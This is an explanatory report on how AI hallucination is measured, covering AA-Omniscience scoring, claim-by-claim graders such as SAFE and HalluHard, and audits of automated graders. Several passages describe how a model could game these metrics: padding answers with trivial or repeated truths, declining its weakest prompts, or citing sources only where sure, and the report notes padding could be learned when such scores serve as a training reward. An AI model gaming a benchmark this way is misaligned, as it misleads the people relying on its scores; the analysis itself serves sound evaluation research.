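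This partly explains why the hallucination rate rose when Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%, and the net score stayed level. If the number of wrong answers had not changed, the higher accuracy alone would have raised the hallucination rate by about 3.5 points.

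The announcement describes the 72.6% as the share of questions Fable 5.1 attempted among those it did not answer correctly. This does not match the formula, because it would include partly correct answers, while the published figure counts only wrong ones. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of all questions and answered 67.2% correctly, so the rate as the announcement describes it would be about 80%.

### New questions and a new grader

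The highest accuracy on the test rose from 39% at launch to 57% in Artificial Analysis's results for April 2026, and to 67% by September. In October the firm released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed saturated questions, which had become too easy to separate the models, and the 600 questions it had published in 2025. It also corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones. The firm warns against comparing scores across the two versions. Most models have a lower net score on version 1.1 because the questions changed.

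Fable 5.1 is an exception:

| Claude Fable 5.1 | Version 1, September 2026 | Version 1.1, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 67.2% | 68% |
| Net score | 43 | 46 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 23.8% | 22% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 72.6% | about 69% |

The 69% comes from rounded figures, and the true value could be between 65% and 73%, so we see no clear change in the model's hallucination rate. Removing easy questions should have lowered its accuracy, but corrected reference answers may have raised it, as with SimpleQA Verified. Artificial Analysis does not report the effect of each change separately.

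The original grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Jackson and colleagues chose because it agreed with human graders more often than three alternatives did. Gemini 3 Flash Preview replaced it in the first half of 2026. On August 6, two months before version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, again citing strong agreement with human judgment, so both columns of the table above come from the same grader.

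Claude Fable 5 is a better guide to the effect of the August change because it has version 1 results from before and after. In June, the technology news site The Decoder reported the model's hallucination rate as 55%. By September the rate was 63.6%. This increase of almost nine points is about as large as the increase from Fable 5 to its successor.

Little of the increase in the rate came from additional wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a net score of 40 in June. That score and the 55% rate imply that about 61% of its responses were correct and 21% wrong. In September, 65.4% were correct and 22.0% wrong. The new grader apparently marked more responses as correct and fewer as partly correct or not attempted, which reduced the denominator. The firm may also have run the model again, in which case some of the difference would come from new responses.

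Artificial Analysis described the new grader's effect as small because most models moved by less than a point on its overall ranking. For Fable 5, the gain in accuracy and the higher hallucination rate nearly cancelled out in that ranking. The ranking then weighted accuracy at 8% and the hallucination rate at 4%, so four more points of accuracy added about 0.3 points and the higher hallucination rate subtracted about as much.

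Artificial Analysis tested both Fable models with a feature switched on that lets Anthropic's safety system pass flagged requests to a different Claude model. In June it recorded such transfers in about 8% of tasks across all its tests, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Some of the answers behind Fable 5's rate therefore came from Claude Opus 4.8.

### Five percent of the overall ranking

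Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index, which many developers quote when they release a model. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. The index does not include the net score.

This gives developers a reason to make models abstain more, as Kalai and colleagues wanted from the benchmarks on which developers compete. Gemini 4 Carbon earns about 10.3 of the 15 available points, and Claude Fable 5.1 earns about 8.4. Compared with Carbon, Fable 5.1 gains 0.9 points from its higher accuracy but loses 2.9 from its higher hallucination rate. The hallucination rate has half the weight of accuracy, but the two models differ far more on it.

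A program that always abstained would earn 5 of the 15 points. With the same weights, GPT-5's results at launch would earn 4.9. Always abstaining is still a poor strategy for a strong model such as Fable 5.1, which would lose 3.4 points.

The index has a stranger effect on smaller changes. Suppose Fable 5.1 is asked 1,000 questions, answers 680 correctly and 220 wrongly, and abstains on the other 100. The next table shows what happens if it changes its response to ten questions.

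| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Points of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 680 | 220 | 100 | 68.8% | 8.36 |
| Ten abstentions become correct | 690 | 220 | 90 | 71.0% | 8.35 |
| Ten wrong answers become abstentions | 680 | 210 | 110 | 65.6% | 8.52 |
| Ten wrong answers become correct | 690 | 210 | 100 | 67.7% | 8.51 |

If the model learns the answers to ten questions on which it used to abstain, its score barely changes. The additional accuracy adds 0.10 points, but the smaller denominator raises the hallucination rate, which subtracts 0.11. Abstaining on ten questions that it used to get wrong raises the score about as much as learning the answers to them. Differences of 0.01 are too small to matter because the starting figures are rounded.

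The effect on guessing follows from the same weights. Take a model with accuracy *C* and hallucination rate *H*, both as fractions, that is deciding whether to answer one more question or abstain. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected gain from accuracy is proportional to 10*q*. The expected loss from the hallucination rate is proportional to 5(1 − *q* + *Hq*)/(1 − *C*), where the term *Hq* reflects the smaller denominator after a correct answer. The gain exceeds the loss only if

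*q* > 1 / (2(1 − *C*) + 1 − *H*).

For Carbon, the threshold is about 58%, close to the 50% threshold under the net score. For Fable 5.1, the formula gives about 105%, so no additional answer would help, however certain the model was. Because the threshold depends on how much a model already knows and how often it guesses, the index does not set one standard of caution for all models. The net score does set one, since replacing an abstention with a correct answer always adds the same amount.

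## Long answers checked claim by claim in LongFact and HalluHard

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience grade single short answers, but people often ask chatbots for explanations or advice that run to several paragraphs. LongFact (2024) and HalluHard (February 2026) are two of the best-known tests that check such long answers claim by claim. The same model can have a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact and over 60% on HalluHard.

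### One biography, step by step

Suppose a chatbot writes the following about a botanist, whom we can take as an invented example:

> Elin Varga was a Hungarian botanist, born in Szeged in 1902. She studied in Vienna, taught in Budapest and discovered three species of moss. Her much-loved book *Mosses of the Carpathians* appeared in 1938. She died in 1971.

First, a language model splits the text into claims and rewrites them so that they make sense on their own. For example, "She died in 1971" becomes "Elin Varga died in 1971". The first sentence contains four claims and the whole text contains eleven.

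The grader then drops anything it cannot check. In this example, it drops only the opinion that people love the book, which leaves ten claims. It would also drop a remark such as "I am not certain of the dates".

For each remaining claim, the grader looks for evidence, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or on the web, and gives a verdict:

| Claim about Elin Varga | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
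| She was a botanist | obituary | supported |
| She was Hungarian | obituary | supported |
| She was born in Szeged | obituary | supported |
| She was born in 1902 | obituary | supported |
| She studied in Vienna | obituary, which gives Prague | contradicted |
| She taught in Budapest | obituary | supported |
| She discovered three species of moss | botanical index | supported |
| She wrote *Mosses of the Carpathians* | library catalogue | supported |
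| The book appeared in 1938 | library catalogue, which gives 1936 | contradicted |
| She died in 1971 | none found | unverified |

Finally, the tester combines the verdicts. The evidence supports seven of the ten claims, so the precision, or share of claims that are supported, is 70%. The claim-level hallucination rate is 30% if the unverified date of death counts as an error, 20% if only contradicted claims count, and 22% if the tester also removes the unverified claim from the denominator. At the response level, the biography counts as one response with an error.

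The result also depends on how finely the first model splits the text. If it had kept the opening sentence as one claim, there would be seven claims instead of ten. Three would still lack support, so the rate would be 43% for the same biography.

### FActScore and what precision leaves out

*FActScore* (2023) made this procedure into a standard measure. For a response *y* and a chosen knowledge source, it defines

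*f*(*y*) = (claims in *y* that the source supports) / (all claims in *y*).

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it responds to. *OpenFActScore* (2025), which presents an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the measure: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source contains no conflicting or overlapping information.

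The second assumption is the hardest to accept in practice. In an answer about a medicine, a wrong dose and a wrong year of approval each count as one error, although only the wrong dose is likely to hurt anyone. Checks of HalluHard's grader show that the first assumption fails often enough to cause trouble for graders.

Papers also differ in how they combine results across responses. *FActScore* averages the responses' scores, which gives a short response the same weight as a long one, but *OpenFActScore* describes the measure as all supported claims divided by all claims. If one response has two claims, both supported, and another has 18, of which nine are supported, the average score is 75%, but the share of all claims that are supported is 55%.

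Either way, the measure covers precision but not recall, which is how much of the relevant information an answer contains. *FActScore* acknowledges that a model may get a higher score by abstaining too often or stating fewer facts. For example, if a model writes five biographies with a precision of 80% and five with a precision of 40%, its score is 60%. If it declines to write the five worst biographies, its score rises to 80%, because the average includes only the prompts it answers.

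### LongFact, SAFE and F1@K

Wei, Yang and colleagues, a different group from the makers of SimpleQA, introduced LongFact in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). LongFact is a set of questions that call for long answers. It came with an automatic grader, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks claims against the web instead of a fixed source. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *HALLUHARD*. A language model extracts the claims from an answer and writes a Google query for the first one. It reads the resulting snippets and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim, then moves on to the next claim.

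LongFact's makers also added a form of recall. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in a response and *N* the number of unsupported ones. The tester chooses a number *K*, which stands for how many supported facts a reader would want. Then

precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*),

recall at *K* = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*,

F1@*K* = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

F1@K is a harmonic mean, like the F-score in SimpleQA, so a response needs both high precision and enough supported facts to score well. A response with no supported facts scores 0. Its recall term only counts supported facts, without comparing the response to a list of what a good answer should mention.

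The next table applies both measures to five versions of the Varga biography, with *K* set to 20:

| Version | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 3 | 70% | 47% |
| Only the three safest claims | 3 | 0 | 100% | 26% |
| Original, with its seven true claims repeated | 14 | 3 | 82% | 76% |
| Original, plus ten trivial truths | 17 | 3 | 85% | 85% |
| Original, with its three errors corrected | 10 | 0 | 100% | 67% |

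Only the last version required the model to know more about Varga. It has the same precision as the three-claim version, which gets the lowest F1@20 score. But both padded versions score higher on F1@20 than the corrected one. A model can pad an answer by adding statements such as "Szeged is a city in Hungary" or, if the grader does not remove duplicates, by restating facts in new words. This matters more when developers use a claim-based score as a reward in training, since the model may learn to pad.

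Fan and colleagues address the problem in HalluHard by drawing at most five claims at random from each response. They argue that this makes models comparable even if some write much longer answers than others. Sampling stops the longest responses from dominating the total, but on average a sample contains the same share of errors as the full response. The padded biography and the one with three claims would therefore still look better than the original. HalluHard also requires a citation for each claim, which probably does more to counter padding, because few writers cite a source for basic facts such as the location of Szeged.

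LongFact has become too easy for leading models. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart for GPT-5 and earlier models, gives the reasoning version of GPT-5 hallucination rates of 1.1% and 1.4% on LongFact's two question sets and 3.7% on the FActScore prompts. Search reduced these to 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Weaker models had more room to improve. On the FActScore prompts, the seven models in the first chart had rates between 3.7% and 37.7% without search, while the five models tested with search all had rates below 6%.

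Fan and colleagues attribute such low rates partly to LongFact's choice of topics, which the web covers extensively. They also criticize SAFE for checking claims only against search snippets. SAFE can reject a true claim if the supporting evidence is in a table or a footnote deep in a document, and it can accept a false one if a snippet is worded ambiguously.

### What HalluHard asks for

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools, and a language model wrote another 50 in the style of California bar exams. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers posted by 2023. Half of those papers have over 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30, so the test includes material that models have probably rarely seen in training. The medical questions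 draw on published guidelines. Experts in each field reviewed the questions.

Each conversation has three turns. The model under test first answers an opening question. In each of the next two turns, a second language model plays the user, reading the conversation so far and asking a natural follow-up question. All models get the same opening questions, but the follow-ups vary because they depend on each model's earlier answers.

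Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text of the answer, so the grader has a specific document to check and can separate two kinds of failure. A reference failure is a citation that the grader cannot match to a real source, and a content failure is a claim that the cited source does not fully support.

Fan and colleagues illustrate the second kind with a model that cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but writes that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA's questions are required to have answers that do not change over time. A reader who only looked up the paper's title would not find the error.

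The grader searches for each claim in up to five rounds, with up to five results per round. Unlike SAFE, it can stop early when it has enough evidence, and it can open web pages and PDFs to read the full text. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content. If it cannot reach a verdict, it passes the claim to a language model that can search the web by itself.

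A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails on either point. This is stricter than counting only false or invented statements, because a true statement also counts if the model cites a source that does not contain it. Under the grader's instructions, one wrong detail in a citation, such as the year, is enough for a reference failure, and partial support is a content failure. A hallucination rate of 60% therefore means 60% of the checked claims lacked proper support from their citation, though an unknown share of those claims are true.

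HalluHard is more lenient in another respect. The grader only extracts claims that have a citation, so a false statement without one does not affect the rate. It also skips hedges and expressions of uncertainty. A model could lower its rate by adding citations only where it was sure of them, even if it made just as many errors in the rest of the answer. The instruction to cite every factual statement discourages this, but ignoring the instruction does not raise the rate.

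Programming responses are graded differently because code rarely comes with citations. The grader checks the whole response for instructions to install nonexistent software, imports of nonexistent packages or functions, and calls to an invented function or an invented option of a real one. For example, `pandas.read_jsonl` looks like a function in the data library pandas but doesn't exist. A single such error makes the whole response count as a hallucination, so the programming figures are rates per response, while the others are rates per claim.

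To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of law, research and medicine. Three turns per question and up to five claims per turn gave at most 1,500 claims per model in each field. In programming, they graded all 600 responses.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with and without search

Without search, the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 87.3% on research questions and 46.9% on legal ones. Its average over the four fields was 64.8%, compared with the 1.1% and 1.4% that OpenAI reported for LongFact. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the questions, the demand for citations, the definition of an error and the grader. Fan and colleagues do not measure how much each contributes.

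They tested two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both with and without search:

| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
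| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The average in the last row mixes claim-level and response-level rates, so it is not a share of either claims or responses. Across the three fields with claim-level rates, search reduced the average from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus 4.5 and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2. The summary on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* gives about 30% for both models with search, which is accurate for Opus 4.5 but too low for GPT-5.2.

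For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. The last column below is the total hallucination rate minus the reference failure rate, which leaves the rate of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Research questions, share of claims | Reference failure | Content failure | Real source that does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
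| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

The first two columns overlap because a grader that cannot find the source normally marks the content as unsupported too. Much of the fall in content failures therefore follows automatically from the fall in reference failures.

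Search made invented and garbled references much rarer for both models. A model that has just retrieved a paper can copy its title and authors instead of recalling them. For Opus 4.5, search also halved the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. For GPT-5.2, that share only fell from 47.2% to 46.2%.

Search gave GPT-5.2 many more real sources that it could have misreported, but it misreported them at a lower rate. Among claims with a real source, the share without support fell from 66% to 49%. For Opus 4.5, it fell from 74% to 24%. Even with search, about half of GPT-5.2's real references did not fully support the text, and a user would have to read the sources to find out which.

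Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons for these content failures. First, many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results, so a model may have written about a paper after seeing only its abstract or a snippet. Second, Claude cited many more encyclopedia-type pages, while GPT cited research papers more often. The advantage of Opus 4.5 may therefore come partly from its preference for pages it could read in full, and does not necessarily mean that it reports its sources more carefully.

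The hallucination rate was sometimes higher with search, rising from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 in law and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus 4.5 in programming. Most of the increase for Opus 4.5 came from Elixir, a less common language, where the rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%. The rate rose by two or three points in Python and Scala and stayed the same in R.

Neither overall increase shows that search does harm, because differences of two or three points can easily arise by chance with 1,500 claims or 600 responses. When Fan and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 at a different temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, its rate on research questions moved by 1.8 points. The falls in research and medicine are far larger than these differences.

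These figures describe models from late 2025, each using its developer's search tool. They do not isolate the value of search in general, since a tool that could open PDFs might have given GPT-5.2 a very different result. Fan and colleagues did not test Google's Gemini models with search because their grader could not open the links those models returned.

### More reasoning, longer answers

Fan and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering legal questions without search. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Reasoning made almost no difference for DeepSeek's models, which averaged 75.8% without it and 76.8% with it.

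For Opus 4.5, the rate of unsupported claims was slightly lower at the high setting (44.8%) than at the low one (46.2%), but the high setting also produced more claims to check. The grader collected 1,454 claims at the high setting and 1,184 at the low one, even though it took no more than five from any response. Multiplying these by the rates gives about 651 unsupported claims at the high setting and 547 at the low one, so a reader of the longer answers would see more unsupported claims.

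Long answers also seem to discourage abstention. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about things that were obscure or did not exist, such as a glaciated peak called Mount Everbriar. Models abstained much more often than they did in the long answers. They usually identified invented artworks and papers as unfamiliar, but tended to guess about real ones that few people have written about. Fan and colleagues suspect that models have seen just enough about such items to prompt a guess. Reasoning again had mixed effects, as it made GPT-5.2 abstain more, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

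### Errors that return in later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model receiving the entire conversation, including its own earlier answers, each time it responds. If the first answer contains a false reference, that reference stays in the model's input with nothing marking it as false. The model may then cite it again or build on what it claimed the source contained.

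To look for this effect, they counted how many incorrect references from the first turn came back later in conversations about research:

| Model, without search | Incorrect references in first turn | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
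| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |

Errors do carry over from earlier turns, but the counts are too small to account for most of the errors in later turns. Opus 4.5 repeated only ten bad references across all its research conversations. An early error might also lead to later errors that this count doesn't include, for example if the model keeps a false idea but attributes it to a new source.

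Another possible cause is that later questions are harder. The model that plays the user has instructions to be specific and, in law, to focus on precedents and principles. A specific follow-up may call for details that the tested model is less likely to get right than the general rule it explained in its first answer. An experiment could separate the two causes by correcting the errors in the first answer and then asking the same follow-up questions.

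Results from programming conversations suggest that the type of follow-up matters. The hallucination rate fell in later turns, even though the model could still see its earlier mistakes. Fan and colleagues observed that these conversations usually begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to one function or one bug, which leaves less room for invented code.

### How far to trust HalluHard's grader

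Fan and colleagues tested the grader on ten responses to research questions. Two postgraduate students extracted the claims and checked each one against the cited papers, which took about ten hours. The grader found 128 claims, including all 120 that both students had found. Seven of the other eight were valid claims that at least one student had missed, and one was a mistake.

The researchers then compared verdicts on the shared claims. They included SAFE and an OpenAI model with web search, and used the students' agreed labels as the standard:

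| Agreement | On the reference | On the content |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard's grader with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

HalluHard's grader did best on content, the hardest part of the task. Its lead over SAFE is only about seven claims out of 120, so the gap could be noticeably different on another ten responses. In half of the cases where SAFE was wrong about the content and HalluHard's grader was right, SAFE had too little of the source text. In one such case, SAFE's snippets described a review of particle physics only in general terms, so SAFE rejected a claim that the full text supported.

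Most of the other disagreements between the graders came from differences in strictness, as did most of those between the two students. One student wanted the source to use the claim's own terms, while the other accepted a clear match in meaning. HalluHard's grader was sometimes too strict. It rejected a reference because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645. It also rejected a summary of a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the model had added examples of questions a physics teacher might ask, which were not in the book but fitted its advice.

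For legal questions, one annotator reviewed 100 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. The annotator knew the grader's verdicts, which may have increased agreement. The grader was sometimes too lenient, as when it accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that the cited court opinion does not state.

About 12% of content verdicts are in dispute, so the grader's errors could move a rate by up to 12 points if they all ran in one direction. The examples run in both directions, so the real effect is probably smaller. The 54-point fall for Opus 4.5 on research questions is too large for these errors to explain. In law, they could easily account for the two-point gap between GPT-5.2 with and without search, and for the gap of under three points between the two models with search. Fan and colleagues did these human checks only for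 research and law, so the accuracy of the medical and programming verdicts is less certain.

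## An audit of automated graders on 900 answers

Most of the hallucination rates described so far come from automated graders, and the human checks of those graders were small. OpenAI's researchers read 300 SimpleQA grades, and two students checked ten HalluHard responses. Valjakka and colleagues ran a larger check, comparing seven language-model graders and several simpler programs with human labels on 900 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed well with the human labels under one definition of hallucination but did little better than chance under another.

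### Human labels and Cohen's kappa

Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered the same 300 questions, giving 900 answers. The questions came in nearly equal numbers from three public datasets. TriviaQA questions test single facts, HotpotQA questions require a model to combine several facts, and TruthfulQA questions, such as "Can you teach an old dog new tricks?", invite a common misconception.

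One annotator labelled all 900 answers by the correctness rule, which accepts true details that the reference lacks. The annotator could search the web when the reference did not settle a claim. By this standard, 401 answers were hallucinations. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (90.3%).

Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who labelled answers by tossing a coin would still agree on about half. Cohen's kappa, written κ, removes the part expected by chance:

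κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of answers on which the two annotators agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same number of hallucination labels at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For these two annotators *p*<sub>e</sub> was about 0.497, so kappa was (0.903 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497), or 0.81.

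Kappa is most useful when one label is rare. If 95 of 100 answers are correct, a program that marks every answer correct agrees with a careful human 95% of the time. Its kappa is 0, because chance agreement is also 95%.

### The same graders with two definitions

Valjakka and colleagues gave each language-model grader the question, the reference and the answer. In the faithfulness prompt, they told it to flag any claim the reference did not support. The correctness prompt used the annotators' rule. The table compares the graders' results with the first annotator's labels. A false alarm is a flag on an answer the annotator accepted, and a miss is a hallucination the grader accepted. Kappa is the average over the three answering models.

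| Grader | κ, faithfulness prompt | κ, correctness prompt | False alarms / misses, faithfulness | False alarms / misses, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 84 / 43 | 54 / 58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 381 / 4 | 76 / 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.72 | 255 / 15 | 58 / 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.65 | 172 / 50 | 65 / 90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 181 / 61 | 51 / 136 |
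| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 278 / 48 | 95 / 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 | 0.33 | 216 / 108 | 26 / 260 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 correct answers. It was probably following its instructions closely, since most of these models add details that a short reference does not contain. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same instructions, accepted most of those details. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the two differed, but a tester using this prompt would have published a very different hallucination rate depending on which grader they chose.

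The correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. To separate the two effects, the team wrote a long version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt, and ran all four with GPT-5-mini. Nearly all of the difference came from the definition. Kappa was 0.41 for the short faithfulness prompt and 0.31 for the long one, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for the short and long correctness prompts.

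Another experiment tested whether added details caused the false alarms. The researchers took 138 answers that both annotators had accepted and used a language model to cut each one to its core answer, which reduced the average length from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, with the faithfulness prompt, flagged 53% of the full answers and 23% of the shortened ones. One answer it stopped flagging had correctly named Melbourne as the city the River Yarra flows through and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria.

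Even with the better definition in the correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B, the weakest grader, missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations. Like all the other graders, it had earlier passed a check with six simple cases, including a correct answer that added true information. Passing a few easy examples is therefore poor evidence that a grader will work on real answers.

### Word overlap and detectors that measured length

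Before language models became common as graders, many researchers labelled answers by their similarity to the reference. A popular measure is ROUGE-L. If *L* is the number of words in the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order (other words may come between them), then

ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

Researchers typically count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3 or 0.5. The answer about the River Yarra has 19 words, including the one-word reference, "Melbourne". It scores 2 / 20, or 0.1, and so counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "the Treaty of Paris" and a model answers "the Treaty of Rome", three of the four words match, so this wrong answer scores 0.75 and passes.

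Valjakka and colleagues chose the ROUGE-L cutoffs that best matched the human labels. These were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual ones, and even with these cutoffs kappa averaged only 0.40. BERTScore, which compares representations of the words' meaning instead of the words themselves, did no better. The team also tried an entailment model, which is trained to classify whether one text follows from another. It flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers, because a long answer almost never follows from a short reference.

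Such labels had already misled researchers who build hallucination detectors. A detector tries to identify wrong answers without a reference, for example from the model's confidence. To test one, researchers need to know which answers really are wrong, and many took those labels from ROUGE. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested six detectors with ROUGE labels and again with labels from GPT-4o-mini. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer, so a coin toss would score 0.5. These are four of the results for Mistral-7B's answers to questions from Google searches:

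| Detector | What it uses | Score with ROUGE labels | Score with GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | how improbable the model found its own words | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| eRank | patterns in the model's internal states | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Eigenscore | consistency of internal states across repeated answers | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | variation in meaning across repeated answers | 0.84 | 0.73 |

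Perplexity's score fell by 31%. The paper gives 45.9% because it divides the fall by the lower score rather than the original. With answers from Llama-3.1-8B, scores generally fell less, and some rose.

Janiak and colleagues trace much of the detectors' apparent success to answer length. Answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the ROUGE cutoff, whether or not they were true, so a detector could predict the labels from length alone. Eigenscore's output correlated with answer length at over 0.8 for both models. When the researchers repeated the sentences in each answer four times, which added no facts, the detection score on one dataset rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

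To check the new labels from GPT-4o-mini, three people labelled 200 answers, a sample chosen to include many on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. They judged 40% of the answers flagged by ROUGE to be hallucinations, compared with 74% of those flagged by GPT-4o-mini. The new labels were much better, but still had many errors on these difficult cases. GPT-4o-mini also counted refusals as hallucinations, which would penalize a model for admitting that it doesn't know.

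Even with GPT-4o-mini's labels, wrong answers tended to be longer. For Mistral-7B, the average length of ten repeated answers detected wrong answers nearly as well as semantic entropy did, scoring 0.71 against 0.73. Some of this pattern may come from the grader, because Valjakka and colleagues found that language-model graders make more errors on long answers.

Later work has moved away from similarity labels. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) used GPT-4o to label Arabic and English answers because the similarity measure in the method it built on handles Arabic poorly and can miss valid paraphrases. Human labels are safer than either, but expensive. The competition described in *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), which involved detecting errors in Arabic answers, used human-checked labels. The best detector scored 0.77 on new questions, well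 below the scores detectors had reached with ROUGE labels.

### Why some answers are easier to grade

Automated grading can match human grading almost perfectly. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) had two people label 400 short answers to mathematics, reading and factual questions, including some from SimpleQA. The two agreed on 97.5% of the answers, a kappa of 0.95. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a kappa of 0.97 with one person and 0.93 with the other.

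Some of these questions came from HotpotQA, which Valjakka and colleagues also used, so the subject matter does not fully explain the better agreement. A likelier reason is that Chauhan and colleagues asked their annotators only whether an answer matched the reference. Valjakka's annotators also had to check every other specific claim in the answer, often without help from the reference. Chauhan and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade long answers of about 32 claims each, but the 400 answers that humans checked were all short, so the high kappa does not show how well it graded the long ones.

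Agreement between annotators also depends on the labels they are given. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two annotators sorted news-like texts written by language models into true, misleading, false and unverifiable. On the 60 texts that both annotators read, kappa was only 0.15. Every disagreement was about whether a text was true or unverifiable, which may depend on how long an annotator is willing to search. When the researchers asked only whether a text was problematic, the two annotators agreed completely.

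Neither figure should be taken at face value. Most of the texts were true, so chance agreement was high. If both annotators had called 80% of the texts true and the rest unverifiable, a kappa of 0.15 would mean that they agreed on about 73%. The perfect agreement is based on very few cases. Only eight of the 150 texts in the full audit were misleading, all because of a made-up statistic that the researchers had introduced through a prompt.

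A clear task still requires a capable grader. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked language models for his own biography and marked the errors himself. He then gave five graders a list of all the false statements he had found and asked which ones appeared in each biography. GPT-4o-mini found 34% of the errors, and only 25% of its flags were right. Gemini 3 Pro, the best grader by overall score, found 87.5% of the errors, and 99% of its flags were right. The graders could not use the list to find errors that were not on it.

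In the audit of 900 answers, the graders disagreed with the first annotator much more often on long answers. With the correctness prompt, the three best graders disagreed on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. They disagreed on 20–23% of another 258 answers, which had hit a length limit and stopped mid-text. On the complete answers, Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.81, close to the second human annotator's 0.83. On the unfinished ones, its kappa fell to 0.58, while the second annotator's fell only to 0.75.

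SimpleQA is thus close to the easiest case for an automated grader, which only has to compare a short answer with one reference. Long answers are harder to grade, even one claim at a time. SAFE, for example, agreed with student annotators on content 82% of the time. A three-point difference between two models can be meaningful on SimpleQA, but on a test of long answers it may come entirely from the grader.

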